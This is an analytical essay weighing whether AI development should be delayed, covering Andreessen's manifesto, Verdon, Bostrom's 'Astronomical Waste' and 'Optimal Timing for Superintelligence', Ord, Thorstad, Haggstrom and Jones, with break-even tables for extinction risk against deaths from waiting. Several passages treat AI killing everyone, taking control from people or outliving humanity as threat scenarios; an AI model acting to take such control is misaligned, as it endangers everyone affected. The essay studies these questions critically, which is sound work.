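Andreessen names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Birth rates are falling and resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going for ever. Growth pays for research, welfare programmes and defence, while people in a stagnant society fight over what there is. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value and the rest goes to everyone else. Andreessen would like to see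 energy use rise a thousandfold and the population reach 50 billion or more.

He is largely right about the past. Vaccines, electric light and better crops have made life longer and easier for billions of people. But Nordhaus's figure measures how the gains from past inventions were shared, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a new one is to do great harm. The historical record also can't include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

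Andreessen also believes that more technology can solve any material problem. Technology often supplies the solution, but people may need a rule before they use it. American carmakers, for example, fitted catalytic converters widely only after the law limited exhaust fumes. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but replies that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed.

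Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. He describes six decades of "demoralization" under names such as existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, trust and safety, and risk management. His other enemies include stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, regulatory capture, universities' "ivory tower", the precautionary principle and the wish for a smaller population. Calling existential risk a demoralising idea does not show that the risk is small, and the manifesto contains no estimate of it.

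In the argument's best-known line, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths which AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Part of this deserves to be taken seriously. People who die waiting for a cure count as much as people who die in an accident, and they are easier to overlook. Estimates of how many there might be come later. But "any" is too strong, since a delay that prevents a disaster saves lives. Murder also normally requires an intention to kill. If foreseeable deaths are enough, the word also fits a company that releases a system it has good reason to think will kill people.

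Unlike Land, Andreessen insists that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and that people will remain the masters of technology. His own values would therefore favour stopping the next AI model if there were strong evidence that it would take control away from people. He disagrees with longtermists mostly about what is likely to happen. Longtermists' disagreement with the e/acc of the 2022 notes is also about what would be worth having.

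### What has changed since

Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026, it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast in which the two answer listeners' questions about the manifesto. The repost doesn't show whether Andreessen would now change any of it.

Verdon's views have shifted a little. He debated Buterin in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), posted that April. A few months later, he told Hsu that he used to want "pure decentralization" but now thinks some balance with central authority is important. He thinks that authority should make only a few broad decisions, much as the Federal Reserve does for the economy. He also said that, as Beff Jezos, he had taken the most extreme position available because Twitter rewarded extremes and he wanted to counter the people warning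 of doom. His old posts may therefore overstate his views.

He has kept the thermodynamic theory, and says he is working on papers about it with people from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's laboratory, but he now emphasizes the concentration of power. He thinks the greatest danger is that one company or country gets AI far more capable than anyone else's, and he wants individuals to have something like a Second Amendment right to own computing power. Many longtermists share this worry, although some think giving everyone powerful AI would be even more dangerous.

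He told Hsu that "maybe we can have some" regulation, but that no current proposal has the right scope. He would prefer none until people understand how the technology works. Advocates of a slowdown also think AI is poorly understood, but they conclude that companies should wait until people understand it better before making it much more powerful.

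## Weighing delay when all future generations count

To judge whether companies should wait, people need some idea of how much a year's delay must improve safety to be worthwhile. The best-known answer for those who hold an impersonal view, and so count everyone who might ever live, comes from "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the first half, which an accelerationist could accept, Bostrom argues that delaying technology means losing an enormous number of lives. He then argues that safety is still worth far more than speed.

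### The lives that delay costs

Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could settle other star systems and live on the energy of their stars. Those stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so each year of delay wastes energy that nobody can recover. He considers our local supercluster of galaxies, which has about 10^13 stars. With ten billion people around each star, it could hold 10^23 people at once. If each person lives for a century, every second of delay means about 30 trillion fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 100 trillion. If the civilisation ran human minds on computers instead, he thinks a century's delay could mean 10^38 fewer lives.

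The people counted in these figures do not exist yet. Bostrom works out what follows for a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible and counts it as a loss when a good life never starts. Such a person might seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

But extinction would lose all of those lives, while a delay loses only the first few. Suppose humanity could live among the stars for a billion years. A one-year delay loses a billionth of that future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion. In general, a delay of d years before a future of T years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than d/T. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of up to 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion. Bostrom writes "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for several billion years.

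The huge population figures cancel out. If each star could support twice as many people, the losses from delay and extinction would both double, and the break-even would stay the same. It depends only on how long the future lasts. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* uses the age of the universe, about 10 billion years, to estimate that a year's delay probably loses no more than one part in 10 billion. That makes the break-even another ten times lower.

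Bostrom sums up his advice to utilitarians as "Minimize existential risk!" He doesn't extend it to people with other moral views. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) counts only people alive now and often favours moving quickly.

### When everything comes a year earlier

Bostrom's calculation shows that speed is worth little compared with safety, and Toby Ord has since asked whether it is worth anything at all. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future as a curve whose height at any moment represents how well humanity is doing, so the area under it is the value of the whole future. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left, so people get every improvement sooner and each later generation seems to gain.

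But the curve has to end somewhere. If it ends on a fixed date, perhaps when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, humanity swaps one year at today's standard for an extra year at the final standard, which is a gain if the final year is better than this one. But people may also cause the end themselves, for instance by inventing a weapon that kills everyone. Faster progress then brings the weapon forward too, and humanity gets the same future minus one year at today's standard. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

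The table applies Ord's formulas to a hypothetical future lasting a million years. A year is worth 1 unit today, 10 units at the end and 9 units on average, so the whole future is worth 9 million units.

| Change | End date | Effect on the value of the future | Does the effect grow if the future is longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All progress comes one year early | Fixed | +9 | No |
| All progress comes one year early | Also one year early | −1 | No |
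| All progress is permanently 1% faster | Fixed | about +9,900 | Yes |
| All progress is permanently 1% faster | Comes sooner in proportion | about −89,000 | Yes |
| The chance of surviving the near future rises by a millionth of itself | Fixed | +9 | Yes |
| The chance of surviving the near future rises by a hundredth of itself | Fixed | +90,000 | Yes |

A one-year advance is worth about as much here as a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds of survival. Ord thinks improving the odds by that much would be far easier, since advancing the whole world by a year might take something like a year's work from everyone alive.

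A delay reverses the signs in the first two rows. If humanity will inevitably destroy itself with some technology, delaying all progress by a year adds a year of life at today's standard, even if nobody uses that year to make anything safer.

Accelerationists could reply that AI belongs in the third row, because it would make all later progress faster. Ord accepts that a permanent speed-up can happen and suggests the agricultural and industrial revolutions as examples. But a permanent speed-up only counts in full if it would never have happened otherwise. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably just made it start earlier. Several companies are now building similar AI systems, so the first to succeed would probably also just make the speed-up start earlier.

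Ord calls himself an advocate for progress and says he finds the result troubling. He doesn't claim that progress is bad or say which kind of ending is more likely. He objects that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives without showing whether it has also brought humanity's end closer. One reply is that getting through a dangerous period faster might avoid some of the danger. Another, which *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* points to, is an economic argument that growth can eventually make people safer. Both replies concern how long humanity will last rather than how much better each year will be.

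### If the future is likely to be short

The sum should use how long humanity will last on average, which may be far less than the billion years it could last. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers a constant risk of extinction, r, in every century. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving one century, (1 − r)² of surviving two, and so on. These chances add up to (1 − r)/r expected centuries. If r is 20%, which is close to several well-known estimates for the present century, humanity can expect only four more centuries.

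| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected length of the future | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion years | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 9,900 years | 1 in 9,900 |
| 20% | 400 years | 1 in 400 |

These figures treat a year of waiting as worthless compared with the later years it postpones. If it is worth half as much as a later year, the required cuts in risk halve. Even so, the bottom row is demanding, because a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points. Some proposals might still meet that standard. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and a five-year delay halved that chance, the delay would lower the risk by five percentage points, more than the 1.25 required.

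Thorstad concludes that if the risk of catastrophe stays the same every century, removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one extra century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 1%. A higher risk makes catastrophe more likely now, but it also leaves a shorter expected future to save. So people who expect every century to be dangerous can't also appeal to a future lasting a billion years.

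Other dangers matter for the same reason. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of what $250 billion of biosecurity spending would achieve. In the most favourable of their three models, the spending saves a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, because many of the people saved from a pandemic die of something else. If the spending also lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life saved.

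Longtermists usually answer that the danger will pass, because humanity has recently learned how to destroy itself and will be fairly safe once it learns to manage that power. This would preserve most of Bostrom's result, but only if safety comes soon and is nearly complete. Suppose each dangerous century carries a 20% risk of extinction, and an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If there are two dangerous centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the action is worth 16 centuries of life. If there are 20 dangerous centuries, it is worth less than half a century, since humanity will probably die out before the safe period begins.

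Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. If new technology made this century dangerous, even more powerful technology could make the next one worse. He also thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser lacks detail. Greater unity between countries, for example, might make governments care up to 20 times as much about extinction, but the longtermist case needs a much larger change. These are good objections to a vague faith in progress. However, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will protect humanity from other dangers, which is what many longtermists who worry about AI hope for.

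That hope strengthens the case against waiting, because people remain exposed to those other dangers until they have safe AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger from AI against this background risk. In the model, a successful superintelligent system ends all other extinction risk, so waiting helps only while each year of safety work raises the chance of success, in relative terms, by more than that year's background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the danger from AI falls by a tenth each year, people should wait until the danger from AI is down to about 1%. Starting from 10%, that takes about 22 years. If the background risk is 1% a year, they should go ahead at about 9%, after only a year or so.

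A longtermist doesn't need to be confident that the future will be long. Someone who thinks humanity has a 99% chance of lasting 400 more years and a 1% chance of lasting a billion still expects an average of about 10 million years, so a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers extinction risk by one in 10 million. Thorstad's pessimism has to be almost certainly right before it changes the answer much. But even the 1% is a strong claim, because to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to bring extinction risk below one in 10 million per century and keep it there. If the chance of a billion-year future is instead one in a million, and humanity otherwise has 400 years left, the average falls to about 1,400 years and the break-even rises to roughly 1 in 1,400.

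### Would human extinction lose everything?

Bostrom's calculation also treats the future as worthless if humanity dies out. That may be about right for an asteroid strike, but AI systems could outlive the people who built them. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Matthew Barnett, a critic of AI pauses, argues that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species, a point close to the worthy-successor view.

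If AI systems would achieve 90% of the value that humanity would have achieved, extinction loses only a tenth as much, and the break-even rises from one in a billion to one in 100 million, which is still tiny. The argument for delay disappears only if AI successors would do about as well as humanity or better. They could also do much worse than nothing. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* raises the possibility that uncontrolled AI would spread through space and create a future worse than one with people in it. If that future contained vast suffering, preventing it would justify even longer delays.

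### Which way does delay push the risk?

If a delay raises the risk, the same arithmetic counts against it just as heavily.

Suppose a one-year delay either lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000 or raises it by the same amount, perhaps because a more reckless developer catches up. Someone who thinks the good result has a 51% chance expects the delay to reduce the risk by 1 in 50,000. That is 20,000 times the break-even reduction, so the delay looks hugely worthwhile. If they thought the bad result had the 51% chance instead, they should consider the delay a huge mistake and want AI sooner, however much that harms people today. Some economists also think a stagnant society would be in more danger.

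Longtermists can't settle whether delay is worthwhile by pointing to the size of the future, because a larger future raises the stakes of both delaying and going ahead. They need evidence about what people would do with the extra time. With so much at stake, small differences in that evidence matter enormously, which is a reason to collect more of it rather than trust a hunch.

### Does the arithmetic justify endless delay?

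Critics object that a principle that can justify waiting 10 million years for one percentage point of safety can justify almost any delay. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites Bostrom's figure as a sign that some in the movement would accept an indefinite pause. It also mentions MacAskill's suggestion that humanity might spend "a million years" reflecting before doing anything irreversible.

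Barnett gives a more realistic example in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (Eevee, 2024), an online discussion. He would reject a five-year delay that reduced existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, though he might campaign for one that reduced it by 10 percentage points. On Bostrom's arithmetic, the smaller reduction would justify a delay of up to 10,000 years, 2,000 times longer than the one Barnett rejects. Many people would agree with Barnett, particularly if the delay also held up a cure for cancer.

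Another participant answered that, for a total utilitarian, existential risk really is that much worse than slower progress. This answer is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who sees the example as a reason to doubt total utilitarianism.

A better reply is that the arithmetic doesn't justify waiting forever, because each further year of delay must reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile. If the danger from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the yearly improvement drops below one in a billion after about 150 years, and people should then stop waiting. With the 0.1% background risk used earlier, they should stop after about 22 years. Bostrom's 10 million years is the longest delay that a one-percentage-point reduction in risk could justify, and nobody has described a safety programme that would need so long. Still, 150 years is longer than anyone now alive will live, and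 far longer than most supporters of a pause have in mind.

Barnett would solve the problem by giving less weight to distant benefits, because they are harder to predict. With a discount of 1% a year, an endless future at a constant standard is worth about 100 years, and a one-year delay has to reduce the risk by about a percentage point to be justified. But uncertainty may not grow at a steady rate. If a catastrophe kills everyone, we can predict fairly well that there will be no people in a thousand years or in a million.

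Others object to what philosophers call fanaticism, which is letting very unlikely outcomes decide the matter. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the example of a one-in-a-trillion chance of a billion billion years of life for a whole population, which has the same expected value as a million such years for certain. Few people would give up the certain million years for that gamble.

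In the PauseAI discussion, one critic compared the argument for a pause to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an absurdly large reward. Greg Colbourn, who supports a pause, replied that a 1% chance of catastrophe is not comparable, and that no other industry could impose such a risk. He is right that 1% is not comparable, but the one-in-a-billion threshold applies to the chance that a particular delay prevents a catastrophe, not the chance that AI causes one. A delay that would halve a 1% risk doesn't rely on tiny probabilities, unlike one whose supporters can claim only a one-in-a-billion chance that it would prevent a catastrophe.

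Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain level. That avoids Pascal's mugging, but it could also lead a government to reject precautions that are worthwhile together. If a million separate precautions each lowered the risk by one in a hundred million, a government that ignored them all would miss a one-percentage-point reduction in risk.

People who want AI slowed can share the critics' unease. Haggstrom calls AI accelerationism abhorrent in *Full speed ahead!*, but he also recalls feeling "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take one of Bostrom's earlier calculations literally. In that calculation, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives.

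In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on the longtermist argument, because doing so would require people today to accept extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk. They argue that governments don't need the longtermist argument, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already gives them good reason to prevent catastrophes. A government that takes this advice has to show that a delay would do its own citizens more good than harm.

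## Weighing delay when only people now alive count

On a person-affecting view, extinction means the loss of eight billion lives rather than the whole future, so deaths during a delay matter much more by comparison. Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" that safety matters far more than speed, but he examines the person-affecting case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He finds that, under many sets of assumptions, people alive today would live longer on average if companies built superintelligent AI fairly soon, even at a substantial risk of killing everyone.

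### A plain count of deaths

About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.75% of the 8.3 billion alive. If superintelligent AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance only if the delay lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, or about 1 in 130. For someone who counts a billion years of future generations, the threshold is one in a billion.

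Some delays would meet this much stricter standard. If AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and a year of safety work removes a tenth of that risk, the risk falls by two percentage points, which saves far more people than die from waiting. If the chance is 5%, the same work lowers it by only half a point, and more people die from waiting than the extra safety saves. A risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting about ten years, until it reaches roughly 7%.

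This is the best version of Andreessen's claim that slowing AI leads to deaths, but it assumes that AI would end nearly all deaths, including those from old age, and that nothing else would prevent them in the meantime. If AI would prevent only half of those deaths, the break-even falls to less than 0.4 points. The count also treats every death alike, although most people who die this year are old and a catastrophe would kill children too. The two kinds of death are equally bad only if AI could make old people young again. If it could cure diseases but not ageing, people who die during a delay would each lose far fewer years than those who die in a catastrophe.

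### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which people who want a ban often use. The patient might die during the operation, but the disease will be fatal without it, and a successful operation would bring many healthy years. It may be sensible to wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long.

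He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Launching raises the average person's expected years of life, adjusted for quality, if the risk of killing everyone is below

1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If a person's yearly chance of dying stays constant, their remaining life expectancy in years is one divided by that chance, so m₀ is 1/40 for someone who can expect to live 40 more years.

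Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live for another 1,400 years. People already expect to live another 40 years, so if life became longer but no better, the threshold would be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Making those 60 years twice as good as life today would raise it to 67%.

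The 97% threshold depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year, but many people value distant years less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years now and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18, so the threshold drops to 44%. If life after superintelligence is twice as good, the threshold rises to 72%.

Most people are also cautious about risking their lives, and few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Bostrom allows for this with a formula from health economics in which doubling a person's remaining life makes it worth only about 1.7 times as much. When this is combined with the discount and the better life, the threshold is 61%. Even that is far above most estimates of the risk from AI, but a high threshold shows only that launching now is better than never launching, and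 waiting a few years might be better than either.

### How long to wait

To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it. The average person lives longest if developers launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which the risk shrinks, about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year. With his figures this comes to 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% gets there in about eight months.

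The table gives some of his results. Columns two to five show the best wait, with each column adding an assumption to the one before it. The last column shows how much risk remains at launch under all of these assumptions.

| Starting risk, and its fall each year | Counting years of life only | With a 3% discount | If life also becomes twice as good | With caution about gambles | Risk left at launch |
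|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 10% | none | none | none | none | 5% |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 20%, falling by 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 4.1% |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50%, falling by 1% | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 80%, falling by 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years | 58.1% |

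Waits are short when safety work goes very fast, because researchers soon finish it, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits come when the risk is very high and safety work is slow but still useful. Discounting usually makes people more patient, because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries. But if life after superintelligence would be much better, discounting can make them less patient, because they want that life to start soon.

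### The death rate in the model

On the plain count, a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year justified waiting about ten years, but Bostrom's model gives eight months. The death rate explains most of the difference. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which is about right, and that the chance of dying is the same every year. Together, these assumptions imply that 2.5% of people die each year, or about 200 million. The real figure is 0.75%, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now.

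The model therefore overstates the loss from a short delay more than threefold. If we put the real death rate into its formula and let it rise slowly as people age, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 7%, which again takes about ten years. The correction matters less if people discount the future and expect life to become twice as good, when it lengthens the best wait from nothing to a little over two years.

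Bostrom derives the 2.5% rate from ordinary life expectancy, not from a forecast of wars, pandemics and other disasters. The rate could still be right if such disasters were likely to kill another 1.75% of people each year on average. The mistake is largest for waits of months or a few years, which are the subject of his main conclusions. It shrinks for waits of many decades, because by then most people alive today would be dying.

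### Pausing once AGI exists

Safety work will probably go faster at some stages than at others. Today researchers can study only the forerunners of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Once a developer has AGI, researchers can test the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects the risk to fall quickly then, and more slowly later as researchers run out of easy problems.

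In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first three or four months after AGI exists, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months. If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause before launch is about nine months if the starting risk is 20%, 16 months if it is 50%, and a little over two years if it is 80%.

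Bostrom also considers the case where people can choose how quickly to reach AGI, and finds that they often do best to hurry. He sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI would otherwise take ten years and the starting risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately, then pause for 16 months before launching it, still nearly nine years ahead of schedule.

Most of the benefit comes from the pause. The next table uses his rates of safety progress for that case, but with the real death rate.

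| Plan | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today survives both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Build AGI now and launch at once | 20% | 80% |
| Build AGI now and pause for 16 months | 10.5% | 89% |
| Build AGI in ten years and launch at once | 12% | 81% |
| Build AGI in ten years and pause for 16 months | 6.3% | 85% |

If developers hurry, the pause improves a person's chances by nine percentage points. Hurrying improves them by about four points if a pause follows, and slightly lowers them if it doesn't. Accelerationists who quote only the first half of Bostrom's slogan, about hurrying, leave out the pause, which improves a person's chances more.

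Developers also might not pause, and a pause might not help so much. Bostrom himself wrote that it was unclear which company was ahead and that any lead amounted to a few months. No one knows whether the risk will fall quickly once AGI exists. If it keeps falling by only 5% a year, a 16-month pause lowers it from 20% to about 19%, and hurrying to AGI gains almost nothing.

Bostrom doesn't recommend any particular policy in the paper, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. But he thinks developers could gain the most from a brief pause if they took it in the final stage, before full deployment.

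### Letting tests decide

A fixed date is a poor plan if people can learn along the way how dangerous a system is. In another version of the model, AGI starts with a 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% chance of killing everyone. Nobody knows which, and all seven are equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of killing everyone fails the test 30% of the time.

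Such tests are useful for identifying very dangerous systems but much less useful for distinguishing between fairly safe ones. Suppose people think a system is equally likely to carry a 10% or an 80% risk. If it passes one test, they should be 82% sure that the risk is 10%. But if the two possibilities were 10% and 20%, a pass would raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 53%.

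Tests can make the best pause longer or shorter. In one scenario, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because systems that keep passing are launched sooner, and the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People do better overall in both cases. This supports tying a delay to test results rather than setting a fixed number of years, as long as developers would hold back a system that failed.

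### The old and the young

People of different ages have conflicting interests in delay, which an average obscures. About 9% of 85-year-olds in the United States die within a year, so an 85-year-old who cares only about personal survival should reject a year's delay unless it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about nine percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough. Sick people, like old people, have less time to wait, and people whose lives are miserable have less reason to accept delay because they would lose less in a catastrophe.

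Some philosophers think that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours launching superintelligence earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from it and the least time to wait. One could object that a person who has already had 70 or 80 good years has had a fair share, and that a launch would put at risk children who haven't. Bostrom thinks this objection confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

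He is probably right that old people value their lives more than younger people assume. But a view that gives priority to the worst off could still favour the young, because a child who dies at six has had much less life than a person who dies at 86, whatever the older person's health. Politics may favour speed anyway. *nick bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a summary on LessWrong, points out that Western politicians tend to be old, which gives them an extra incentive to rush.

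### Killing 97% for certain

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Almost everybody would call this launch monstrous, but it passes the same go/no-go test as a 97% chance of killing everyone, because people would live another 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 years they have left now.

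The gamble is arguably even worse, because it carries a 97% chance that nobody is left, whereas the certain killing would leave about 250 million people who could have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares at all about whether humanity continues therefore has a reason to prefer the certain killing. If that killing is monstrous, it is hard to see how the gamble could be acceptable.

Bostrom has replied that 97% is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, not a level of risk he considers acceptable, and that his later models are more cautious. He adds that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance. He also says the certain killing would leave some people with 1,400 years of life and others with none, which matters to people who care about equality.

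His first point is fair, but the later models still allow very large gambles. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 1% of it a year, the best launch time in the version that includes caution about gambles still carries a 48% chance of killing everyone. The distinction between killing and allowing deaths doesn't help much, because a company that launches a system it thinks is that dangerous is doing more than letting technology advance. The point about equality is better, since everyone in the gamble shares the same fate. Still, few people would accept a policy that probably kills everyone just because it treats them all alike.

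### What people want besides a long life

Haggstrom, a mathematical statistician, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, although a heart patient chooses whether to have the operation. He thinks it would be too much to ask everyone on Earth to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but he would want a solid majority to agree. He also doubts that people share the preferences in the model. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

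Haggstrom's point about consent doesn't depend on his guess about the public, which may be wrong. If most people would accept a 20% risk, a developer could ask them. If they would refuse, telling them that they have misunderstood their own interests is an unusually dangerous kind of paternalism. Bostrom could answer that he is only working out the odds, which patients need to know even if they get the final say. A more basic difference between the operation and a launch is that a failed operation kills only the patient, while a failed launch kills everyone, including healthy people who never wanted it.

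People also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who commented under Bostrom's post, mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom had already considered love for family members, which he thinks roughly cancels out, because parents and grandparents want a safer launch for the young, while the young want an earlier one for the old. That is reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but it can't cancel out the wish for humanity to continue, which living people have even though it concerns future ones. Bostrom left that wish, along with the rest of the case for future generations, for later work.

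Even a weak wish of this kind would change the results a lot. One reader of the post rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. The average person would still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch would fall from nearly 19% to about 6%.

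The strength of the wish is less clear. Another reader argued that people have fewer children than they used to, spend little on the distant future and, according to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, do not see extinction as uniquely bad when simply asked about it. But a separate group of participants, who were asked to think about the long-term consequences, were more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad. Both results are evidence, and the person-affecting model fits the first better than the second.

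Haggstrom's harshest charge is that Bostrom has given himself a "deniability clause", because he can answer objections to a reckless conclusion by saying that he was only exploring what follows from one moral view. When other readers made similar criticisms, Bostrom replied that philosophers do this all the time, that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, and that his earlier papers explored the opposite view in the same way. This is a good defence of writing the paper, but a weaker one of how he phrases some of his conclusions. For example, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without limiting the claim to any moral view.

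Critics also object that death isn't the worst possible outcome, since whoever controls superintelligent AI might keep everyone else alive in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models include only good launches and fatal ones, so they leave out this danger, which would justify waiting longer.

### Cures without superintelligence

Bostrom writes that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Past generations did all die, but medicine will keep improving without superintelligence, and companies already use narrower AI systems to look for drugs. A rule that slowed only the most powerful general systems might hardly affect that work. If better medicine halved the number of deaths during a delay, the delay would need to reduce risk by only half as much to be justified.

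Bostrom accepts that a longer delay can make sense when people are less likely to die while they wait. If scientists were about to slow ageing by 90%, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because people would be less likely to die in those 50 years than they now are in ten. In one of his scenarios with a 50% starting risk, the best length for a pause after AGI exists rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fall to the level of healthy 20-year-olds, and to nearly 15 if people also discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

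Bostrom models the pace of safety work in great detail but doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. One commenter called this a glaring omission in a paper that relies so heavily on the number of people who die each day. Bostrom considers a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is still decades away. That may be right, but AI could speed up medicine well before anyone launches superintelligence, and then part of the benefit he credits to the launch would arrive without it.

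Some deaths also have little to do with a lack of medical knowledge. Nearly five million children under five die every year, most of them from causes doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Superintelligent AI might make treatment cheaper or help poor countries grow richer. But new cures would still have to reach people who can't get existing vaccines, so it is optimistic to assume AI would end almost all deaths.

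New treatments would also take time to reach patients. Bostrom points out that drugs have to pass long clinical trials and that producers then need years to supply the whole world, so he doubts that AI just short of AGI would quickly reduce death rates. But if cures always arrive ten years after the AI that discovers them, delaying the AI by a year still delays every cure by a year. The lag alone therefore doesn't show that a year's delay would lead to few extra deaths, although critics of acceleration sometimes infer that it does. The delay would lead to fewer deaths only if something else limits how soon cures arrive, for example if hospitals and regulators already have more promising drugs than they can test. In that case, faster trials would save more lives than faster AI, and they would not add to the risk of extinction.

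## What economic models say about growth and extinction

In his recent models, Bostrom weighs extinction against deaths from disease and old age. Economists have also asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for getting richer. Some doubt that people have to choose between growth and safety. They argue that richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth could lower the chance that humanity ever dies out.

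### How much risk is wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, treats powerful AI as a gamble. He imagines a planner who cares equally about everyone and decides how long to run the AI. Each year of use makes everyone about 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. When the planner switches the AI off, people keep their new standard of living for good. Jones made up the 1%, and he chose 10% growth, five times the usual American rate, to be deliberately optimistic about AI's benefits.

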